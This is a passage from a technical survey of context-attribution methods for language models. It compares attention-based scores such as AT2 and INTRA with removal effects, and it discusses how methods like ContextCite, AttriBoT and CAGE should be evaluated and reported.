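Cohen-Wang and colleagues used attention as a baseline when they evaluated ContextCite. They averaged the weights over all heads and layers, added them up for each sentence, and judged the scores by the top-*k* drop and LDS. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

Both models answered questions from the same datasets, so the difference probably lies in how their attention is organised. Averaging across heads may work when most heads attend to the relevant sentences and fail when only a few do, but the baseline doesn't test this explanation. Someone with a new model couldn't tell in advance whether averaging would work, and would have to measure some removal effects to find out.

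### Learning a weight for each head

AT2 does this. In the paper that introduced it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how much heads can differ. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football match, and the model's answer listed his three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers in the article. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, put high weights on seemingly unrelated text. When the weights were averaged over all heads, an apparently arbitrary word had the highest score.

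AT2 replaces the average with a weighted sum:

score of source *s* = sum over all heads of θ_head × (attention of that head to *s*).

Each θ is a number that the method learns once per model, as follows:

1. Take 2,000 examples, each with a prompt and an answer that the model wrote.
2. For each example, make 32 random ablations, keeping each source with probability one half, and record the log-odds of the answer.
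3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the sources that the ablation keeps.
4. Adjust the values of θ until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the measurements.

This is ContextCite's linear formula with one change. ContextCite fits a separate weight for each source of each answer, while AT2 computes those weights from attention and fits only the values of θ. Because the training target is a correlation, AT2's scores show only the relative sizes of the effects, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that removing the source will lower the log-odds by 2.

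Unlike an average, a learned weighted sum can be negative. In the two-head example, suppose training gave head 1 a θ of 4 and head 2 a θ of −5. A, B, C and D would score 1.75, 0.55, 0.15 and −1.85. These signs are correct for the right answer. But if each answer is a single token, the documents get the same scores for the wrong answer, for which D's score should be positive. AT2 can get the sign right in general only if the heads attend differently depending on the answer.

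Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets, which covered news summaries and questions about one or several documents. AT2 did about as well as a linear surrogate fitted to each example with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. It also beat a gradient-based method.

AT2 performed about as well when trained on a general set of instructions as when trained on the task itself, and the values it learned by scoring single tokens also worked for whole sentences. In a separate test with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 traced final answers back to sentences in the model's intermediate reasoning with similar success.

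Training AT2 takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 runs, but only once. A surrogate that uses 32 ablations per answer reaches that total after 2,000 answers, and one that uses 256 reaches it after 250. From then on, each new answer takes far less compute with AT2. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring an answer with AT2 took less than half the time of a single forward pass, even when the software hadn't saved the attention weights and had to recompute them.

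Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to prune passages. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, they kept only the highest-scored passages and had the model answer again. Pruning with AT2 scores raised F1 more than pruning with averaged attention or a surrogate using 32 ablations.

Attention weights contain information about removal effects, but averaging them loses much of it for some models. This is weaker than saying that attention explains the answer, because AT2 needed thousands of measured removals to learn which heads to use. Those removals were made by blocking attention to the removed tokens, which may suit an attention-based method better than deleting the text would. And since AT2 approximates a linear formula for random removals, even a perfect version would have that formula's problems with duplicates and necessary pairs.

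### Attention that agrees across models

Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether the internals of an open model can indicate what influences another model. In five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they recorded the attention to each segment of the BoolQ prompts from the position that predicts the answer. They compared these scores with the leave-one-out effects in all eleven models for 27,516 segments from 3,270 prompts, including the instructions and the questions.

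The table shows the median share of variation that one model's attention explained in another model's attention, in its signed leave-one-out effects and in the size of those effects with the sign removed:

| How the heads are combined | Attention | Signed effects | Size of effects | Size of effects, passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 0.2% | 20% | 14% |
| Maximum | 86% | 0.2% | 12% | 12% |
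| Rollout | 86% | 0.3% | 4% | 2% |

Different models attend to much the same text. Even the smallest model had similar attention, although its predictions and removal effects had little in common with those of the others. But attention was almost uninformative about the signed effects. Even when both models came from the group of five, the median for averaged attention was only 0.5%.

These figures compare one model's attention with another model's effects, but they leave little room for attention to predict a model's own effects much better. For two open models with typical values, the attention scores have a correlation of 0.95, and the first model's attention has a correlation of 0.07 with the second model's effects. The second model's attention can then have a correlation of at most 0.38 with its own effects, which would explain 14% of their variation.

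The near-zero figures result partly from how the test defines the sign of an effect. Chlenski and colleagues measured the log-odds of "true" against "false", whichever answer the model gave. Suppose a model answers one question "true" and another "false". In each prompt, removing a sentence with an attention of 0.6 lowers the log-odds of the model's answer by 3, and removing one with an attention of 0.1 lowers them by 0.5. Attention then tracks support for the model's answer perfectly. But measured as drops in the log-odds of "true", the four effects are 3, 0.5, −3 and −0.5, and their correlation with attention is zero. About 62% of BoolQ's correct answers are "true", so the effects don't cancel completely. If the model's answers had that mix, attention in this example would still explain only 2% of the variation in the effects.

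Comparing attention weights with the size of an effect is therefore fairer, and attention has some value by that measure. Part of the 20% in the first row comes from the question, which has both the highest attention and the largest effect in most prompts. For the passage's sentences alone, the figure is 14%, or 11% after adjusting for sentence length.

Another internal signal, how far a removal moved a model's final representation, did much better. On the same passage sentences, this distance in one model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of the removal effects in another model. Measuring the distance requires carrying out the removals, so it doesn't save any runs.

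Rollout did worst, although it is the only one of these scores that includes indirect routes. Within a model, it explained at most 5% of the variation in the averaged or maximum weights, whereas those two explained 67% to 96% of each other's variation. A claim that a model "attended to" a document is therefore incomplete without the method used to combine the heads.

Agreement between models' rollout scores is also a poor sign that the models rely on the same text. Chlenski and colleagues sorted the prompts by how confident the four Qwen models were. From the least to the most confident fifth, agreement between the models' removal effects within a prompt rose from 0.27 to 0.61, while agreement between their rollout scores stayed at about 0.96 throughout.

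### Ranking passages with the decoder's queries

In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) tested a score that builds on attention but differs from the attention weights a model uses while answering. Their system, INTRA, uses an encoder-decoder model, in which the encoder turns each passage into stored vectors and the decoder reads those vectors as it writes. The decoder also chooses which passages to read, so INTRA needs no separate retriever.

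To score a passage, INTRA adds 64 trained tokens to the question and takes the decoder's query vectors at those positions. For each query vector, it finds the best match among the passage's vectors:

score of a passage = sum over query vectors *q* of the largest value of *q*·*k*/√*d* among the passage's vectors *k*.

INTRA scores passages with the same dot product as attention, but the scores don't have to add up to 1. It was trained to give high scores to passages that people had marked as supporting the answer.

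Hoffer and colleagues then checked whether these scores matched removal effects. For each of 7,384 HotpotQA questions, they gave the decoder the 20 highest-scored passages and removed each one in turn, for a total of 147,680 removals. After each removal, they measured the drop in the log-probability of the reference answer and in exact match, the share of generated answers identical to the reference.

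| Rank of the removed passage | Fall in exact match (percentage points) | Fall in log-probability | Marked as supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.43 | 72% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 4–5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 8% |
| 6–10 | −0.5 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 11–20 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 1% |

The top-ranked passages matter more on average. Hoffer and colleagues also compared passages for the same question, counting a passage as influential if removing it lowered the log-probability by more than 0.5. An influential passage scored higher than an uninfluential one 78% of the time. With a simpler score, which matched the encoded question against the same stored vectors, the figure was 66%.

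The ranking fails among the supporting passages. Each HotpotQA question has two, and when INTRA retrieved both, the higher-scoring one was also the more influential in only 47.3% of cases. This is slightly worse than chance (confidence interval 46.0% to 48.6%), though Hoffer and colleagues describe it as no better than chance.

The two passages often differ too much in influence to count as near-ties. In 5,288 of the questions, exactly one supporting passage contained the answer, and the other was a bridge linking the question to it. Removing the passage with the answer lowered the log-probability by 6.05 on average, compared with 0.16 for the bridge. Presumably the decoder could usually find the answer without the bridge if it had the other passage. Yet INTRA ranked the bridge in its top ten for 84% of these questions and the passage with the answer for only 74%.

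This is probably because the training objective rewards equal scores for all the supporting passages of a question, so INTRA was not trained to distinguish which of them the answer depends on more. The supporting passages that it ranked low were, if anything, more influential. Removing one ranked first lowered the log-probability by 2.06, while removing one ranked 11 to 20 lowered it by 3.54. The paper concludes the opposite from these two numbers, that the decoder relies less on supporting passages with low ranks.

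### Why the tests give different results

| Test | Score | Effect it should predict | Answer scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite's baseline | Average over all heads | Removing the top sentences, and random removals | The model's own | Good for Llama-3-8B, poor for Phi-3-mini |
| AT2 | Learned weight for each head | The same | The model's own | About as good as a surrogate for each example |
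| Chlenski and colleagues | Average, maximum or rollout, from another model | Removing one segment | "True" against "false" | Almost nothing on sign, a little on size |
| Hoffer and colleagues | Trained match with the decoder's queries | Removing one passage | The reference answer | Finds influential passages but doesn't order the supporting ones |

The largest difference is between raw and learned combinations of attention weights. AT2 was trained to predict removal effects and INTRA to match human labels, and both succeeded. Chlenski and colleagues used untrained averages and didn't test learned weights on BoolQ, so their results don't contradict AT2's. Learned weights could predict the sign of a removal effect on BoolQ only if some heads attended mainly to sentences that favour "true" and others to sentences that favour "false".

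The sign of an effect also matters less in the tests of ContextCite and AT2. Both measure effects on the answer the model gave, and most sources with a large effect on that answer presumably support it. A score that tracks only the size of effects can therefore do well on these tests, but it would do badly on documents that include several strong distractors.

Finding the relevant sources is also different from ordering them. Most of the 20 passages in INTRA's test had almost no effect, so a score does well if it separates two useful passages from eighteen useless ones, even if it orders the two useful ones at random. The overall correlation between INTRA's score and the change in exact match was only 0.072, which explains 0.5% of the variation and is as low as the figures for signed effects on BoolQ. INTRA's top two passages are still clearly more useful than the rest, so a score can have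 a low correlation over all sources and still produce a useful shortlist.

The choice between scoring the generated answer and scoring the reference answer matters most when the model is wrong. In INTRA's main evaluation, which used five passages per question, the generated answer matched the reference exactly for 48.8% of HotpotQA questions. For many of the others, a passage that led the model to its wrong answer would have a negative effect on the reference answer. Hoffer and colleagues wanted to know which passages help a model answer correctly. Scoring the reference answer is right for that purpose, but not for tracing a wrong answer to its source.

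### When a model attends strongly to a distractor

In the two-head example, D has as much averaged attention as A. One can say that D's tokens had a large share of the weight when the model produced its answer. The attention doesn't show that D misled the model, because at least three situations could produce the same weights:

- D raised the probability of a wrong answer, as in the four-document example.
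- D lowered the probability of the answer that the model gave, but A, B and C outweighed it.
- D changed the model's internal representation in ways that made no difference to the choice between the answers.

Removing D separates the first two situations from the third. The test scores both the right and the wrong answer with D in the prompt and without it. If the log-odds of the right answer rise by 2 without D, then D was lowering the odds of that answer, whichever answer the model gave. If they don't change, D had no effect in this prompt, though it might still mislead the model in a prompt without A.

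A high AT2 score is better evidence of a document's influence than high averaged attention, because it predicts that the given answer will become less probable without the document. If the answer is wrong and D has the highest score, it is reasonable to suspect that D contributed to the error. However, the prediction is based on other examples, and it may have the wrong sign for very short answers.

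Open models attend to much the same sentences whether or not their answers depend on them. Finding that five models all attend to document D is therefore little more evidence that their answers depend on D than finding it in one model.

Attention can still help decide which documents to remove first. With 20 documents, testing only the five with the most attention requires a quarter of the removals. But raw attention explained just 14% of the variation in effect size among BoolQ's passage sentences, so this shortlist can easily omit a document that changed the answer.

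## Whether removal effects deserve to be called ground truth

The tests of attention weights used removal effects as the standard, so any disagreement counted against attention. A good argument for this is that a removal effect is the measured result of an intervention and requires neither human judges nor a theory of how the model works. Liu and colleagues call leave-one-out scores ground truth. They point out that researchers who trace a model's behaviour to its training data rarely have such a standard, because each score would require retraining the model.

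The measured difference is correct by definition as a measure of how much the document's presence changes the answer's probability. A stronger claim is that the difference shows what the model used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reason that if a source led to a statement, removing it should substantially affect the statement. That holds only if nothing else could take the source's place. Duplicate documents could, but one can remove them together. What the model learned in training could also replace the source, and it remains even after every document is removed.

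### When the model already knows the answer

Suppose a model gives an answer with a probability of 0.95 when it has all the documents, and removing document A changes nothing. At least four situations fit this result:

| Situation | All documents | All except A | Only A | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B supplies the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A and B both supply it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
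| The model knows the answer, and A supports it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The model knows the answer, and A is irrelevant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Two more runs distinguish the first two situations from each other and from the rest, but no removal distinguishes the last two from each other. Reading A shows whether it supports the answer, but not whether the model took the answer from it.

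The experiments in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* create this overlap deliberately:

1. Fine-tune Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts, and keep the original models for comparison.
2. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, select three passages from the training texts and three from texts the models did not train on.
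3. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o join them into one document, keeping track of where each came from.
4. Score the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, for both the original and the fine-tuned models.

The training worked. Without any passages, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The paper first compares how each method ranked the passages before and after training. Its measure, rank-biased overlap, is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few places. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the least consistent methods, AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen3-8B, were barely more consistent than chance.

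The paper treats this as a failure on the grounds that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes when the model also knows the fact, but whether it does is the point in dispute. After training, the scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, as they should if the model depends less on the passages. Once all six scores are close to zero, small fluctuations can change their order. The rankings should also differ if the original and fine-tuned models gave different answers to a question.

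The second test is whether the scores show where a passage came from. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the researchers labelled a passage as new information if it had at least an equal share of the total positive score, and as already known otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each passage's relative score with how well the model could recover the answer without any passages. All the methods labelled about half the passages correctly, as guessing would, with a best result of 52%.

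This result was almost inevitable because the test includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any passages. The model needs neither the three new passages nor the three familiar ones, so even a perfect measurement of removal effects could give all six low scores. The result confirms that these scores can't identify a passage's origin, but it doesn't show that they measure removal effects badly.

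### Judging passages by correct answers

The paper proposes judging attribution by whether the selected passages help the model answer correctly, instead of by the probability of whatever it answered. It takes the *k* highest-scored passages and measures the original model's accuracy in four conditions: with no passages, with all of them, with only the top *k*, and with all except the top *k*. Two ratios follow:

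utility = (accuracy with only the top *k* − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none),

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top *k*) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

Suppose accuracy is 40% with no passages, 60% with all six, 50% with only the top one and 45% with the other five. Utility is then 0.5 and removal impact is 0.75. The paper's combined score is the square root of their product, here 0.61. TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of the nine combinations of model and *k*.

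These are still removal experiments, but they measure accuracy and use the model that hasn't learned the facts yet. Like scoring the reference answer, measuring accuracy shows which passages help but can't trace an error to its source.

The accuracy results may also depend on only a few questions. For Llama-3-8B, all 18 ratios for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth after rounding, as they would be if the six passages had raised the number of correct answers by only eight.

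A defender of removal effects can reply that zero is the right score for a document the model didn't need. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list low scores for known facts as an unintuitive behaviour of ContextCite, not as a failure mode. A zero correctly tells an engineer that dropping the document won't change the answer, but it can be misread as a sign that the document is irrelevant. The paper gives the example of a documentation page that correctly describes a function in an old version of a programming library. If the model already knows the function, the page scores low, and a system that discards low-scoring text would lose the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

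### Whether the model read the fact or remembered it

The reply leaves open whether a model that can answer correctly without a document still uses the document when it is present. Changing what the document says can test this. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" with or without a passage on Germany's capital. If it answers "Bonn" when the passage is edited to say Bonn, its answer depends on the passage's content, even though deleting the passage has no effect.

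Abbas and colleagues used replacements of this kind to sort claims into those from passages and those from memory, then tested whether removal scores could reproduce the sorting. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen claim of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen claim of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out reached 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. Removing all the passages at once reached 0.62 to 0.75, presumably because no other passage could then supply the fact. For Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite reached 0.51 with 64 ablations per claim, no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues conclude that deletion measures something other than whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

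Replacement isn't a neutral standard either, because it gives the model a false statement that may contradict what it learned in training. In tests that replaced a true date with a false one, the share of answers from memory depended on how far apart the two dates were. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such tests confuse where an answer came from with how a model resolves a contradiction.

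To avoid contradictions, they built examples where the model had only one source for the answer. They took Wikipedia passages and checked whether the model could supply a name from the passage without seeing it. If it could, they rewrote the passage without the name, so the answer had to come from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the passage. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's hidden states (its internal representations) at the point where the model begins to answer.

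For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the probe's success.

The most relevant test used questions that the model could answer either from memory or from the passage. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from the passage. If those classifications are right, models usually read a fact from the passage even when they already know it, and removal scores do not reflect most of this reading.

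However, the probe may partly detect that a passage contains the answer, whether or not the model took the answer from it. In the training data, the passage contained the answer in every example labelled "passage" and in none labelled "memory". When Brink and colleagues put the answer's exact words into an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.72. Its macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts that contradicted what the model knew, where the answer itself shows which source the model used. The 87.1% is therefore suggestive, but the probe is less reliable when both sources are available than its headline results imply.

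A probe also can't replace removal scores. It can show whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory, but not which of ten documents it came from. Each new model needs its own probe, and training one requires access to the model's hidden states.

### Documents that act through earlier sentences

Removal scores can also miss a document that affected a sentence through an earlier one. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990" and then "He is 34 years old". The birth year sentence has a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.02 without it. Once that sentence is written, the age sentence has a probability of 0.95 with or without the document.

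The document therefore scores zero for the second sentence. But if the model wrote both sentences without the document, the probability of this answer would fall from 0.86 to 0.02. Both results are correct. The zero score measures the document's direct effect on the second sentence, given the earlier text, while the drop in probability includes its effect through that text.

A score for the whole answer includes the 3.8 drop in the first sentence's log-probability, but doesn't show that the age depends on that sentence. This limitation matters more when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning, since the final sentence may depend on the documents almost entirely through earlier steps.

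Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect effects with a method called CAGE:

1. For each sentence of the answer, score every sentence of the prompt and every earlier sentence of the answer, using any existing attribution method.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the others by their sum so that they add up to 1.
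3. Treat each sentence as a point in a graph and each share as the strength of a link to it.
4. Multiply the strengths along every path from a prompt sentence to the sentence being explained, and add up the results.

Suppose "He was born in 1990" gets 0.9 of its influence from document A and 0.1 from document B. "He is 34 years old" gets 0.9 from the first sentence and 0.05 from each document. A's total influence on the age is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86, and B's is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. If we counted only direct influence, A and B would look equally important to the age.

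If *M* is the matrix of direct shares, the totals are

*M* + *M*² + *M*³ + … = *M*(*I* − *M*)⁻¹,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The series ends because each sentence depends only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz added this procedure to five attribution methods and tested it on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. A necessary sentence counted as covered if it received between 0.5 and 1.5 times the share it would get if all the credit were split equally among the necessary sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average.

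This measure is too easy to satisfy. A method that gave every sentence equal credit would get perfect coverage unless the irrelevant sentences outnumbered the necessary ones. Since CAGE tends to spread credit over more sentences, its gains may not mean that it found the necessary ones.

A second test gives better evidence. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences one after another with end-of-sequence markers, starting with the highest-scored, and tracked the probability of the original output. On the three datasets in their main results, the probability fell faster with CAGE in all 80 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems. So tracing indirect paths does help find influential text, though the evidence is again a removal effect.

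CAGE also cannot show that the documents made no difference, because its shares always add up to 1. If a model answered entirely from memory, CAGE would still divide the full credit among the documents. It also sets negative scores to zero, so a distractor that lowers the answer's probability looks irrelevant. Walker and Ewetz defend this step, arguing that negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph. They present the graph as a useful simplification, not as a description of the model's internal computation. They don't compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

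### Each method leads on its own measure

Even someone who accepts removal effects as the standard has to decide which ones to use. The top-1 drop favours leave-one-out and LDS favours ContextCite, because each measure uses the same kind of removal as the method it favours. The comparison in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* shows what this does to the rankings. These are its results for Qwen3-32B:

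| Dataset | Method | Top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | AttriBoT | **41.05** | 54.60 | 0.88 |
| | ContextCite | 40.89 | **55.79** | **0.90** |
| HotpotQA | AttriBoT | **27.02** | 38.16 | 0.75 |
| | ContextCite | 26.51 | **40.06** | **0.77** |
| CNN DailyMail | AttriBoT | **64.02** | **168.55** | 0.84 |
| | ContextCite | 55.90 | 163.64 | **0.85** |
| MS MARCO | AttriBoT | **19.12** | 36.27 | 0.72 |
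| | ContextCite | 18.31 | **40.13** | **0.77** |
| Natural Questions | AttriBoT | **34.42** | 50.64 | 0.89 |
| | ContextCite | 34.24 | **51.50** | **0.91** |

On all five datasets, AttriBoT has the larger top-1 drop while ContextCite has the higher LDS. When five sources are removed instead of one, ContextCite has the larger drop on four of the datasets. Most of the gaps are small, and which method looks better depends on the measure.

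The results for Llama-3-8B don't fit the pattern. On HotpotQA, the top-1 drop was 41.66 for ContextCite and 23.29 for AttriBoT. No method can produce a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out scores if both explain the same answers and divide the text in the same way. The two methods must have explained different answers or divided the text differently, or AttriBoT must have approximated the leave-one-out scores poorly.

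The accuracy-based measure has a similar bias. Utility is high if the top passages are enough by themselves, and one of TracLLM's scores is the probability of the answer when a passage is alone in the prompt. TracLLM had the highest utility for Qwen3-32B, with 0.86 for the top passage, compared with 0.62 for the next best method. But its LDS was lower than that of both AttriBoT and ContextCite on every dataset.

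Liu and colleagues grade methods by how well they recover the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores. They find these sources with a statistical test that checks whether the highest score is too far above the mean to be ordinary variation, removes it and repeats. By this standard, ContextCite needed far more computation than AttriBoT to do equally well. But in the four-document example, A, B and C all have leave-one-out scores of zero, so ContextCite would get no credit for finding all three copies of the answer.

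The same thing happens with Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP by top-*k* drop, and the sources ContextCite found were more influential, especially with few ablations. Nematov and colleagues evaluated both methods against exact Shapley values, and both did very well.

Each of these measures corresponds to a different removal, so none of them is wrong. Someone deciding whether to delete a single document needs the leave-one-out effect, even if another method has a higher LDS. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is incomplete without a description of the removals whose effects the methods should predict.

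### When people mark different evidence

Human annotations, such as the sentences marked in HotpotQA, seem to provide a standard that doesn't depend on how text is removed. AttriBoT's approximations of leave-one-out kept most of the exact method's agreement with these annotations, but this agreement doesn't show that the model relied on the marked sentences.

Annotators mark the text that supports the correct answer, which may not be the text that influenced the model. The model may have learned the fact in training. It may also reach the answer without one of the marked passages. In the tests by Hoffer and colleagues, removing the passage that linked a question to its answer usually had little effect. If the model gives a wrong answer, the text that caused the error should score high, although no annotator would mark it.

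The annotators' marks can also miss copies of a fact, which is why Yuan and colleagues object to evaluations that accept only one location as correct. Agreement with the marks can also be misleading, because a program that only looks for similar wording could match the annotators without running the model.

Disagreement between influence and support can help identify wrong answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They used ContextCite to select the most influential sentences, then asked the model that had written the answer whether it followed from them. The model separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better this way than when it was given the whole context. Some of the gain may come from the shorter prompt. But the method relies on influential sentences sometimes failing to support the answer, and counting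 every such case as an attribution error would discard evidence that the answer may be wrong.

### What to report with a removal score

A removal score is easier to interpret if the study states how it was obtained:

- How the researchers removed the text, for instance by deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder.
- Which answer they scored, and whether they kept the earlier part of it fixed.
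- Which sets of documents they compared, and how much weight each set had in the score.
- Whether any documents repeat each other, and what happens when the copies are removed together.
- How probable the answer is with no documents at all.

The last item takes one extra run per answer and is the only one that shows how much the documents could have added. A complete statement for document A would be: "Deleting A from the four documents leaves the log-odds of the right answer unchanged. Deleting A, B and C together lowers them by 4. With no documents, the model gives the right answer 12% of the time."
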